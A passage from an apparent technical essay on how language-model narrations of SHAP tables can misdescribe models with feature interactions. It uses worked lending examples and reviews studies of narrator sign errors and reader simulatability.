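Estimating the value function can add further error, because it requires averaging over unknown features using a sample of data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard patterns, whose only effect is a single large interaction. With enough data, they could precisely measure an interaction among three features. They could detect an interaction among seven features, but not measure it with a realistic amount of data. Small samples produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

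### Grouping features instead of scoring every group

Another approach is to group interacting features and give each group one number. In the test case, this would produce one short, true line: "High debt, short employment and a missed payment, together +60 points."

Sivill and Flach's Shapley Sets method divides the features into the smallest groups that don't interact with one another, and gives each group its joint value. For their model X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with every feature equal to 1, it gives 1 to X₁ and 2 to the pair X₂ and X₃. When each group is treated as a single feature, these are also the Shapley values, so the usual axioms hold.

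To find the groups quickly, the algorithm tests one feature against all the others at once. If it detects an interaction, it splits the others in half and tests each half. The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But the halving step can miss an interaction that needs three features. In the test case, with a fixed reference applicant, debt interacts with employment and the missed payment together, but with neither separately. The algorithm would leave all three ungrouped and give each a value of 0. Averaging over other applicants should usually avoid this, because pairs of features then show some effect too.

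Xu and colleagues choose groups by a trade-off. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the division of the features into groups S₁, S₂ and so on that minimises

$$\Bigl( f(x) - \sum_i v(S_i) \Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,|S_i|\,(|S_i| - 1)$$

where f(x) is the prediction, measured from the baseline. The first term penalises groups whose separate values don't add up to the prediction, and the second charges λ for every pair of features that share a group. In the test case, keeping the features separate costs 1, grouping two costs 1 + λ, and grouping all three costs 3λ. iSHAP therefore groups all three if λ is below 1/3.

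For the bicycle rentals, SHAP lists winter as a reason for high demand and a medium temperature as a reason against it, which is puzzling. iSHAP groups season, humidity and temperature together, so the explanation is that the day was warm and dry for winter. It also groups Saturday with low wind. These groups are much easier to read than either the SHAP list or the 751 separate scores.

The formula checks only one total, though, so if one pair of features has an interaction of +10 and another pair has −10, the errors cancel and iSHAP groups nothing. To save time, the method also considers grouping only features linked by a statistical test for a non-zero average interaction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss interactions that average to zero. In the model where any two problems are enough, every pair's interaction is +1 in one context and −1 in the other. If the test weights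 the two contexts equally, iSHAP returns the ordinary SHAP table.

A group's value also doesn't show how the features inside it interact. In lending models B and C, the group of debt and employment has the same value of 40, but paying off the debt would remove the whole rise in model B and none of it in model C. Xu and colleagues also report each group's joint value minus the sum of its members' separate values, which is +40 in model B and −40 in model C. Shapley Sets has no such number. It also merges features that interact only through a chain of others, so it could easily put every feature of a model built from many deep trees into one group.

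## How an accurate narration can still misdescribe the model

Most narrators are given an ordinary SHAP table without interaction scores or groups of features. A narrative that repeats this table correctly can still give an applicant a false idea of the lender's model.

### The argument in four steps

1. Models that behave differently can have the same SHAP table.
2. A narrative that is faithful to the table adds no information about which of these models the lender uses.
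3. A sentence such as "your high debt raised your risk by 20 points" leads readers to conclude what would have happened without the high debt.
4. The models give different predictions for that case, so the reader's conclusion is false for at least some of them.

The first premise is arithmetic, as the three lending models show. Real models may rarely be as extreme as models B and C, which would limit the harm the narratives do, but the premise would still be true.

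The second premise looks doubtful, because narrators often write more than the table contains. A language model might guess from general knowledge that debt is riskier for someone who has just started a job, and it would be right about model B. But the prompt is identical for all three models, so the narrator is just as likely to say the same about model A or C. He and Martens's automated checker compares the ranks, signs and values in a narrative with the table. If they all match, it reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table", which would be correct for all three models.

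Each of the three models predicts a different risk for the applicant with low debt. If the models are equally likely, no reader who has only the narrative can identify the correct risk more than a third of the time.

The third premise is about people, so it needs evidence. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that feature-based explanations have the meaning of causal statements, such as "were it not for this value, the outcome would be different". *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) also predicts that people will read an attribution as a claim that the decision would change if that part of the input changed.

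Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested how people read SHAP charts. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit limit. All nine could tell which features had counted for and against the applicant. Four also used the signs and sizes of the SHAP values to predict what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

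In a larger online study with 316 people, some of the questions had no answer in the chart. These questions were about what would happen if a feature increased, what the applicant could change to reach a certain score, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. Participants could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who saw only a SHAP chart and a short description chose it for 28.7% of these questions.

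The people in this study read charts rather than letters. A letter probably makes the inference more tempting because it contains verbs like "raised", but the study didn't test this.

The fourth step follows from the other three, but its conclusion is modest. If the model is nearly additive, as many models of tabular data seem to be, the applicant's inference will often be about right. But a letter about model A looks exactly like one about model C.

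### Is the reader to blame?

The wording "raised your risk by 20 points" is at fault when it misleads an applicant, although defenders of SHAP can blame the applicant for misreading a correct average. People call a match the cause of a fire even though the fire also needed oxygen, and by that standard "raised" is true in model B, because the whole increase disappears without the high debt. "Raised" is false in model C, where short employment alone would have kept the risk at 50%. If "20 points" has its ordinary meaning, the difference that high debt made, the number is wrong in both models.

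Readers may also draw conclusions from which causes an explanation mentions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites experiments by Kirfel and others on events with two causes. People who know which cause is normal can infer from the one a speaker mentions whether both were necessary or either was enough. According to the paper, they can do this because speakers prefer to mention the abnormal cause when both were necessary and the normal cause when either was enough.

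A narrator chooses features by the size of their SHAP values, which are the same in models B and C, so its choice doesn't indicate how the features combine. If the letter singles out an unusually high debt, someone used to human explanations could still conclude that the debt was dangerous only in combination with something else, which is true of model B but not of model C.

The business papers that Ragodos and colleagues examined show that training doesn't reliably prevent overreading. Clear presentation may even encourage it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation. The models were simple and the explanations exact, so any mistakes came from how people read them. The two kinds that people understood best, one of them a bar chart of feature importance, were also especially easy to overinterpret. People who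 read too much into the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

### Does careful wording help?

A careful narrator could write, "High debt contributed 20 points to your predicted risk, averaged over every order in which the features could be added." This is true of all three lending models, so careful wording removes the false statement.

Adding "on average" may not remove the false belief, because many applicants would probably take it to mean an average over other applicants. Those who want to know whether to pay off a debt still have no answer, and 20 is the only number in the letter.

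The online study suggests that a warning can help. A second group used a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the SHAP chart, and why. They later recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.7%. A third group's chatbot also supplied a different explanation that could answer the question, and this group recognised 65.7%. Both groups had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each of two applicants, and then took the test without it.

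Even after a conversation about the chart's limits, people missed half of the questions that it couldn't answer. One cautious sentence in a letter would probably achieve less, although a warning right next to the number might work better than I expect. The study tested neither warning. It did find that people who heard only about the limits rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who heard nothing, which gives a lender a reason to leave the warning out.

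The third group's result suggests that answering the applicant's question is better than qualifying the number. "With low debt, your predicted risk would have been 10%" is shorter and more useful than the careful sentence, but the narrator can't write it from the SHAP table alone, because getting that figure requires running the model again.

### Six kinds of claim

Whether a SHAP table supports a narrative depends on what the narrative claims. The table below assumes interventional SHAP values with a low-debt applicant as the baseline.

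| Claim | Example | Supported if features don't interact? | Supported if they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "Your debt is higher than average." | Yes | Yes |
| Rank | "Debt was the most important factor." | Yes | Only as a ranking of averages |
| Direction | "High debt raised your risk." | Yes, relative to the baseline | Only as an average |
| Reason | "Large debts strain a budget." | No | No |
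| Remedy | "With low debt, your risk would be 20 points lower." | Yes | No |
| General rule | "Debt like yours adds 20 points for anyone." | Yes | No |

Statements of a feature's value can't misdescribe the model because they describe only the applicant. A SHAP value quoted in the text does describe the model, but it holds only as an average.

**Rank.** Suppose a missed payment adds 25 points of risk by itself, while high debt and short employment add 40 points only when they occur together. The SHAP values are 25, 20 and 20, so a narrator will call the missed payment the most important factor. But resetting the missed payment lowers the risk by only 25 points, while resetting either of the other two lowers it by 40.

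"High debt raised your risk" compares the applicant with the baseline, but readers easily take such a statement as a claim about what happens if the feature increases. That claim can be wrong even in a linear model, because the sign of a SHAP value depends on whether the applicant's value is above or below average. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which recovers the weight in a linear model.

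This correction can fail when features interact. Take the model x₁ − 1.5x₁x₂, where the features are independent, average zero and both equal 1 for the applicant. The SHAP value of x₁ is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and dividing it by x₁'s distance from its average, which is 1, leaves it unchanged. The result is positive, but raising x₁ lowers the output for this applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this kind of inference by training ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In almost all their experiments, using SHAP values to predict whether a higher feature value would raise the output was close to random guessing. They did not measure interactions, and their theorem applies even to models with one feature, so interactions can't be the whole explanation.

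**Reason.** The table contains no reasons, so the language model supplies them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explore checking them with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is under a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". Such a test might catch an absurd reason, but it can't show that the predictive model relies on a sensible one. Interactions make the problem worse. In model B, debt has no separate effect, but a sentence about large debts straining a budget gives a reason for one.

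A mistake about the remedy harms the applicant most, since in model C paying off the debt would achieve nothing. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found that feature-relevance explanations made people wrongly think they knew enough to change a feature and get the outcome they wanted.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) tries to make SHAP a better guide to such changes by using counterfactuals, which are similar cases with a different outcome, to choose the background data. This version beat existing methods on the paper's own measure of how well attributions guide changes. The reference applicant in the three lending models already has a low predicted risk, so they are cases where a better baseline is not enough.

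Readers may take a narration about one applicant as a general rule. Without interactions, a given level of debt has the same SHAP value for every applicant, but in model B the same debt adds nothing for applicants with long employment. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, all nine participants assumed that trends plotted for one applicant also held for others, although those plots showed how the prediction changes with a feature and were not SHAP charts.

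A typical narrative mixes several of these claims in one sentence. For example, "Your high debt, the most important factor, raised your risk because it leaves less room for repayments" contains a value, a rank, a direction and a reason. The usual checks cover the first three but not the reason.

### A simulation in which half the effect was an interaction

The closest controlled evidence comes from education, not lending. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk trained a small language model to estimate how much a student would benefit from a course and to explain its estimate. Its training examples came from a pipeline in which an estimator calculated each student's benefit, a decomposition split the benefit into contributions, and a larger language model described the contributions in prose.

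They simulated the students, so they knew the true benefit. Apart from its overall level and scale, it was

$$\tau(x) = L(x_1) + D(x_2) + \sqrt{2}\,x_1 x_3$$

L and D are one-feature curves, each scaled to a variance of 1. The last term, the interaction, has a variance of 2, which is half of the total. Another 18 features did not affect the benefit.

The decomposition used accumulated local effects instead of SHAP. This method builds a curve for each feature from small local changes in the output. The decomposition also included one term for the strongest pair of features and reported whatever was left as a remainder. Pan and colleagues rejected SHAP as their main tool partly because it divides interactions among the features and leaves no remainder. They wanted to check that the narratives mentioned what the decomposition couldn't explain.

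The pipeline started from the true benefits in one condition and from an X-learner's estimates of them in the other. An X-learner is a standard method for estimating individual effects when each student either took the course or didn't.

| | True benefits | X-learner estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Variance recovered by one-feature terms | 0.496 | 0.73 |
| Variance recovered after adding one pair | 0.969 | 0.79 |
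| Correlation of the small model's estimates with the truth | 0.91–0.93 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Share of cited features with no real influence | 0% | 26% |
| Narratives that pass the grounding check | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With the true benefits, one-feature terms recovered almost exactly the half that isn't interaction, and a single pair of features recovered nearly all of the rest. The X-learner understated the interaction before any language model wrote about it, so its estimates looked much more additive than the true benefits. Someone who saw only the 0.73 would conclude that interactions matter little.

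The last row hardly changes because the grounding check tests whether every number and category in the prose matches the decomposition that the small model produced, so it can't detect a bad decomposition. In one version of the simulation, about 97% of students benefited from the course. The small model trained on X-learner estimates recommended the course to every student whom the course would clearly harm, and its narratives passed the check as often as usual.

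Pan and colleagues then applied the pipeline to 9,167 American students to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses increase the chance of enrolling at a four-year college. One-feature terms explained 0.68 of the variance in the X-learner's estimates, and adding the interaction between earlier mathematics achievement and school climate raised this to 0.74. The true effects for these students are unknown. They may be nearly additive, or the estimator may have made them look that way, as it did in the simulation. Although 98.8% of the narratives passed the full audit, it doesn't count leaving out the interaction as an error. The small model mentioned the interaction for 16% of students, compared with 28% in the pipeline it had learned from.

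This is good evidence that checking the prose can't reveal a mistake made earlier. It is weaker evidence about SHAP, for two reasons. First, the decomposition puts a missing interaction in the remainder, where a reader can see it. For a student with x₁ = x₃ = 1, the interaction adds 1.41 in the formula's units. SHAP values that use average students as the baseline would split this evenly, giving each feature 0.71 and leaving no remainder, so the 0.496 is not a score for SHAP.

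Second, the flaw was in the estimator. If the X-learner is the model being explained, a narrative that repeats its mistakes describes the model accurately but is wrong about the students. In the lending example, the error arises one step later, when the table simplifies the model. The simulation also had only five repetitions, though the results in the table's last row barely varied.

### The missing experiment

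No published study seems to have both varied the strength of feature interactions and scored SHAP narratives against the model itself. *Quality Without Usefulness* comes closest. It tested whether a judge could predict if the model's output would be higher, lower or similar after the three most influential features of a case were changed. The judge was right 53% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 58% with a narrative as well, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the experiment did not vary how strongly the features interact, it can't show whether interactions caused the judge's mistakes.

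A cleaner design would use the whole family of models that the lending models belong to. These models all have the same SHAP table, but the interaction I varies from −40 to +40 points, and each feature separately adds 20 − I/2 points. The narrator would get the same prompt for every model, so any change in how well the narratives describe the model must come from the interaction.

Researchers could then:

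1. have several narrators write many narratives from this table, some with a warning about averages;
2. sort the claims into the six kinds, and check each one against the table;
3. check each claim about the model again by running the model on the input that the claim concerns;
4. ask readers to predict the output for changed applicants, with "cannot tell" as an option.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a procedure for question-answering models that would suit the last step. The reader predicts the model's answer to a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one, and the difference measures what the explanation adds.

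Part of the result is predictable. Agreement with the SHAP table should stay the same whatever the interaction is, but a claim that low debt would reduce the risk by 20 points will be wrong by half the size of the interaction. Nobody knows how often narratives include such claims, how often readers infer them from vaguer sentences, or how much a warning helps.

A second stage should use trained models. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* provides a template, with eight features, eight scenarios of known structure and three kinds of model (a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network). In some scenarios, the exact interaction for each case is c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the features' averages, so researchers could vary the interaction's strength by changing c.

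The experiment could also show that the argument fails in practice. If most readers of an ordinary narrative chose "cannot tell" when asked about the risk with low debt, the third premise would be false. The letter would then leave out how the features combine without misleading most readers about it.

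## When the narrator changes what the table says

A narrator that copies the SHAP table correctly still omits whatever the table omits. Narrators also make their own mistakes, many of which tend to replace a direction that sounds wrong with one that sounds right. Interactions can produce directions that sound wrong, so these mistakes could be more common for predictions whose tables are already misleading.

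### How a second language model scores a narrative

Most of the studies here score narratives with a method that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative and a list of feature descriptions, but not the SHAP values. For each feature it finds, it returns the feature's place in the order of importance, the direction of its influence, and its value if the narrative gives one. An ordinary program then compares these with the table and computes three scores:

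- **Rank accuracy:** the share of features that the narrative puts in the right place.
- **Sign accuracy:** the share of features with the right direction.
- **Value accuracy:** the share of stated feature values, such as a 48-month loan, that are correct.

Suppose a table lists a missed payment at +25, high debt at +20 and home ownership at −8. The letter lists high debt first, the missed payment second and home ownership third, all as reasons for refusal. Sign accuracy is 2/3, because home ownership counted in the applicant's favour. Rank accuracy is 1/3, because high debt and the missed payment are both in the wrong place.

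The extractor makes few mistakes with signs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features to produce 60 faulty narratives, and their check flagged all 60. People wrote another 60 narratives, of which seven contained real mistakes or unclear wording. The check wrongly flagged one of the 53 correct ones. Even though it caught all 60 faulty narratives, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. Shuffling also tends to put several mistakes into one narrative, so this test doesn't show that the extractor would detect a single wrong sign.

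Van den Bulck and colleagues used a different extractor and checked 100 of its results by hand. It got 94 narratives completely right, and only one of the six errors concerned a sign. With three features per narrative, that is an error in about one sign in 300.

Ranks are harder to extract from a narrative than signs, because words like "slightly" and "minor" often don't settle which of two features matters more. When He and Martens had five language models read the same 100 narratives, average rank accuracy ranged from 86% to 91% depending on which model did the reading, while sign accuracy stayed between 95% and 96%. A difference of a few points in rank accuracy therefore means little, and sign accuracy is the better guide to what narrators get wrong.

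### Directions that sound wrong

When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave narrators reversed tables, the narrators restored 15% to 31% of the original signs. They accepted the reversed order of importance almost completely, with only 1% to 6% of ranks matching the original. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain the restored signs, since the narrators followed the table's order closely.

The contrast is clearest for the German loan data. All four narrators stated at least 98% of the signs correctly when given the correct tables, but when given the reversed tables, they changed between 21% and 40% of the signs back to the original. In the school results data, they changed the sign most often for the number of classes a student had failed before, presumably because it is hard to explain why failing more classes would help someone pass.

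Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues caution against attributing this to common sense. Flipping a reversed sign restores the original, and most original signs are intuitive, so even random flips would mostly look sensible. But random flips wouldn't explain why the narrators made so many more errors on reversed tables than on correct ones.

Later work sometimes overstates this result. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), for example, summarises it as a finding that invented feature effects were common across models and prompts. With correct tables and the full prompt, the narrators got 96% to 99.6% of the signs right, compared with 97% for the human writers. A much shorter prompt lowered sign accuracy to between 77% and 92%, but the highest error rates came from tables the researchers had deliberately made absurd.

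Correct tables can also contain surprising signs. Of the 100 DeepSeek-V3 narratives that He and Martens started from, 31 had at least one error. Sign accuracy was 95.8%, rank accuracy 90% and value accuracy 99%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because He and Martens picked the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. When five other language models wrote first drafts, sign accuracy ranged from 92% for Llama 3.3 to 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

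He and Martens list counterintuitive features as a separate cause of error. In one such case, DeepSeek-V3.2's narrative about a student still matched common sense instead of the table after feedback had spelled out the correction.

They also tried adding a coherence agent, a language model that suggests edits to make the text flow better. They write that it may suggest reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense, but their example only changes the order of the sentences. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the agent raised the number of narratives with reported errors from 9 to 28 out of 100. Rank accuracy fell from 96% to 86%, but sign accuracy only fell from 99.3% to 98%, so the harm was mostly to the order of the features. In one case the agent even drew attention to a surprising direction, suggesting the word "paradoxically" for a sentence about a patient whose young age had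 raised the predicted risk of diabetes.

### Letters that have to justify a refusal

Van den Bulck and colleagues published the largest and most recent of these tests in November 2026. It covered 400 people, 100 from each of four datasets on loans, employment, school results and law school admission. Each person had received an unfavourable decision, and five narrators each wrote a letter explaining it from the top three features.

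| Narrator | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. The two small models at the bottom of the table made this error on between 51% and 59% of all favourable features, slightly worse than chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it on 3%.

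Some of these errors come from the narrator's prior associations with a feature. In the German loan data, three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". They account for 43% of the sign errors in that dataset, and GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly. In the employment data, one to five years of experience was favourable in every case, but GPT-4o-mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 letters.

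Errors like this were more common for women in the employment sample. GPT-4o-mini stated the direction of the most important feature correctly for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. More of the women had one to five years of experience (53%, compared with 26% of the men), and the errors seem to depend on experience itself rather than on age. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers relabelled young employees as older.

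Other errors come from having to justify the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the LLM had to write a letter explaining why the student was being sent to remedial classes. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini also sometimes changed the facts, telling employees with outside job offers that they had received few.

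The study's design probably made this second kind of error more common. Van den Bulck and colleagues set the thresholds to produce enough refusals to analyse. A 10% predicted risk of failing was enough to send a student to remedial classes, and this rule sent 100 of the 130 students in the test set there. With a threshold this low, a student can get an unfavourable decision even though the main features are in their favour. An accurate letter would have given the threshold, which was in the prompt, as the reason.

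Pratama and Tseng describe a similar failure in one credit case. A 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and their model predicted a 94% risk of default. The narrator was Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the four main drivers of the prediction, with scores that combined SHAP and LIME.

Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans all increased the risk, although all three had negative scores. It didn't mention the loan size, whose score was almost three times as large as any other. Age wasn't among the four drivers in the prompt, so Phi-2 had no basis for mentioning it. Pratama and Tseng say that one case can't show how often such errors happen.

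They think the narrator's prior associations about credit overrode the scores. That would explain the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not income. A narrator that associated high income with safety would have described income as lowering the risk, in line with its negative score. More likely, Phi-2 took the high risk from the prompt and presented every feature it mentioned as a reason for it.

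### Do sign errors gather where features interact?

These results suggest that narrators might amplify the problems that interactions cause:

1. An interaction can give a feature a SHAP value with a surprising sign.
2. Narrators often replace surprising signs with the ones they expect.
3. Narrators should therefore make more sign errors where interactions are strong.

The first step is arithmetic, and the experiments above support the second. The third is an inference, and the four studies can't show whether it is true because none of them computed interaction values for the features whose signs the narrators changed.

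The effect may well be small, because with two features, an interaction reverses the sign of a SHAP value only if it has the opposite sign to the feature's effect alone and is more than twice as large. That doesn't happen in lending models A, B or C, where both SHAP values are +20, so even a strong interaction can leave the narrator with nothing to "correct".

Causes other than interactions also produce surprising signs, and they probably account for the best-documented flips. One to five years of experience was favourable for every employee who had it, whatever their other features were. An interaction would probably have made the sign vary from one employee to another. The constant sign looks more like an effect of experience by itself that the model learned from its data, although the sample included only people with unfavourable decisions.

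Pratama and Tseng come closest to making the connection. They found that the SHAP value of income had its more common sign for only 53% of the 100 applicants they examined. They attribute some of this to interaction, because income "raises risk when paired with a large principal" and lowers it otherwise. But they didn't measure the interaction, and the near-even split is weak evidence of it. Even in an additive model, the sign depends on whether an applicant's income is high or low, so we would expect a split near half. Comparing applicants with similar incomes would be a better test.

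The audited case doesn't fit the description either. The applicant asked for an amount equal to a full year's income, so under that description income should have raised the risk. Phi-2 wrote that it did, but income's score was negative.

A statement that contradicts the SHAP table can still be partly true of the model. Model D in the table below is the earlier example of a reversed sign, with a SHAP value of −5. Model E has the same SHAP table but behaves differently. The applicant has both short employment and high debt.

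| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither problem | 30% | 30% |
| Risk with short employment only | 40% | 10% |
| Risk with high debt only | 60% | 30% |
| Risk with both | 40% | 40% |
| SHAP value of short employment | −5 | −5 |
| SHAP value of high debt | 15 | 15 |

A narrator may reverse a result that looks odd, writing that short employment raised the risk when the table shows that it lowered it. The automatic check counts this as an error for both model D and model E. In model D, short employment alone does raise the risk, from 30% to 40%, but the sentence would mislead this applicant, whose risk would rise to 60% with longer employment. In model E, short employment alone lowers the risk, but the sentence is right about this applicant, whose risk would fall to 30% with longer employment.

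The narrator gets the same table for both models, so the changed sign matches either effect only by luck. Sign accuracy can't distinguish a flip that happens to help the applicant from one that harms them.

Researchers could test the amplification argument without writing new letters. Van den Bulck and colleagues have published their narratives and extractions, and they explained random forests, for which fast algorithms can compute pairwise interactions. The test would compare how often narrators flip a sign when the SHAP value and the effect alone disagree with how often they flip one when the two agree. GPT-4o-mini made roughly 345 sign errors on about 1,200 features, which is probably enough for a first look, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only about 17.

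### Reasons and joint effects that the table doesn't contain

A narrator can also get every sign right but add a false claim about the model. In one example from He and Martens, a football team had 64% possession but scored no goals. The narrator correctly wrote that possession slightly raised the team's chances of an award, but added that "possession alone doesn't guarantee" creative play and that the team couldn't score from the chances it created.

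A reader could easily conclude that possession would have counted for more if the team had scored, which would be an interaction between possession and goals. The model might work that way, but the narrator had only a separate number for each feature. This narrative still passed the check because the extractor returns one entry per feature and cannot record a joint effect. The three scores therefore don't measure how often narrators invent such effects.

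An LLM may also invent a reason when a SHAP value has a surprising sign. For one student, having no absences counted against passing. The coherence agent proposed the explanation that the model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors", but nothing in the table supports this. The real reason might be an interaction, for example if perfect attendance counts against only those students who also have some other feature. Readers are less likely to look for that interaction if the narrative already gives them an explanation.

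Readers can't tell from the quality of a reason whether the sign is right. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues expected the reasons given for reversed signs to sound less plausible and therefore to have higher perplexity. They found no consistent increase, and perplexity fell for two of the four narrators. Apparently, the narrators either gave plausible reasons for the false signs or changed them back to the true ones without saying so.

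### What falls outside the top few features

Pratama and Tseng measured how much of the table their prompt leaves out. Their model has 17 inputs after encoding, and the top four account for an average of 72.3% of the total size of an applicant's attributions. For a typical applicant, it takes six inputs to reach 80%.

The missing features can include one of two that interact. Suppose high debt alone has no effect, short employment alone lowers the risk by 20 points, and their interaction adds 40 points. The SHAP value of debt is 0 + 20 = 20, and that of short employment is −20 + 20 = 0. The list then omits short employment, and the letter gives debt as the only reason. But in this model, high debt adds 40 points only when employment is short, and otherwise adds nothing.

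Narratives also rank features less accurately when the list is longer. When He and Martens doubled the number of features from four to eight, sign accuracy in the starting narratives stayed at about 94% to 96%, depending on the extractor, but rank accuracy fell from between 85% and 91% to between 66% and 78%. A longer letter would mention more of what mattered, but its order would be less reliable.

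### Do stronger narrators solve the problem?

These seem to be mostly the failings of small or old language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made sign errors on 1.4% of features, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them on about 2% in their first drafts. Even these aren't the latest models, since Van den Bulck and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to proofread their paper, but not to write letters. They expect narratives to keep getting more faithful to the table, which seems right.

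Research on language models that explain their own answers has found a similar pattern. Mayne and colleagues classed about 15% of the explanations from two small models as highly misleading, compared with about 7% for frontier models, which is still a high rate. However, explaining their own answers is a different task from narrating a SHAP table.

Some organisations will keep using small narrators anyway. For a lender, privacy is a better reason to do so than cost, because the lender can run a small model on its own computers instead of sending applicants' details to another company. Cost is a poor reason because, at the batch price Van den Bulck and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text of a 250-word letter costs about a quarter of a cent, plus a small amount for the prompt.

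A low error rate per feature also adds up. With three features per letter, an error rate of 1.4% means that up to about 4% of letters contain a wrong direction. Some of these may be the extractor's mistakes, but the real errors probably aren't spread evenly. On the three German loan values that sound bad but aren't, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were right only 80% to 94% of the time, compared with 98% and 93% across all features in that dataset. The average score can therefore be high while applicants with unusual profiles still get wrong letters.

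A better narrator can remove the errors that narration adds, but not those inherited from the SHAP table. For models D and E, a narrator that never contradicts the table would tell both applicants that short employment lowered their risk by 5 points, although short employment doesn't change anyone's risk by 5 points in either model.

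## Whether a reader can predict the model from the narrative

A simulatability test checks a narrative against the model itself, so it can reveal what the SHAP table left out, which comparing the narrative with the table can't. Someone reads the narrative and predicts the model's output for changed inputs, and researchers then run the model to check the prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which reports such tests with both people and language models, treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

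Most studies of SHAP narratives have collected ratings instead, and the ratings are much more favourable than the few tests of prediction.

### What the explanation adds

Readers can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so the test has a first round without the explanation and a second with it. In both, the reader sees the original case, the model's output for it, and the changed case. The simulatability gain is the increase in accuracy from the first round to the second.

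A reader who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A value of 1 means readers with the explanation predict everything correctly, 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads them.

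Mayne and colleagues had 18 language models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five language models then predicted the answers for 7,000 changed cases. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible gain. The averages for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible gain, but Gemma 3 12B's explanations on moral dilemmas made predictions less accurate, with a gain of −30%.

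Not all of this gain comes from information about the model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with those of other model families that had given the same answers, the normalised gain fell only from 36% to 32%. Any sensible reason for an answer seems to help. Explanations also made the predictors less likely to expect a change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them.

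The gain depends on the reader as well as the explanation, even after it is normalised to make readers easier to compare. Calculated from the published accuracies, the normalised gain is about 34% when Qwen3-32B makes the predictions and 24% when GPT-5 mini does.

### How the lending letter would do

These explanations came from the models themselves, but the same test works for SHAP narratives. Suppose the applicant with high debt and short employment receives the earlier letter, which says each problem raised the predicted risk by 20 points. A reader who takes the letter literally would predict the following.

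| Change to the applicant | Reader's prediction | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 30% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Long employment | 30% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct predictions | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If readers without the letter got one prediction in three right, the normalised gain would be 1 for model A and 0 for models B and C. If they got half right, it would be −1/3 for B and C.

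A test that only changed both features together would miss the problem, because the reader predicts the result correctly for all three models. Changing one feature at a time shows that the letter is wrong about B and C, but the cause could simply be that its numbers are too small or too large. Comparing the separate changes with the joint change shows that the cause is the interaction. Changing both features lowers the risk by 40 points in every model. The two separate reductions add up to 40 points in model A (20 each), 80 in B and 0 in C. The difference from 40 is the interaction, +40 in B and −40 in C.

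The result also depends on how the question is asked. If asked only whether low debt would raise the risk, lower it or leave it the same, the reader would say that it lowers the risk, which is right for both A and B. If asked whether the lender would still refuse the loan, the reader would be wrong about B if the lender refuses anyone above 25%, but wrong about C if the limit is 40%. Only a question about the size of the change reveals both errors.

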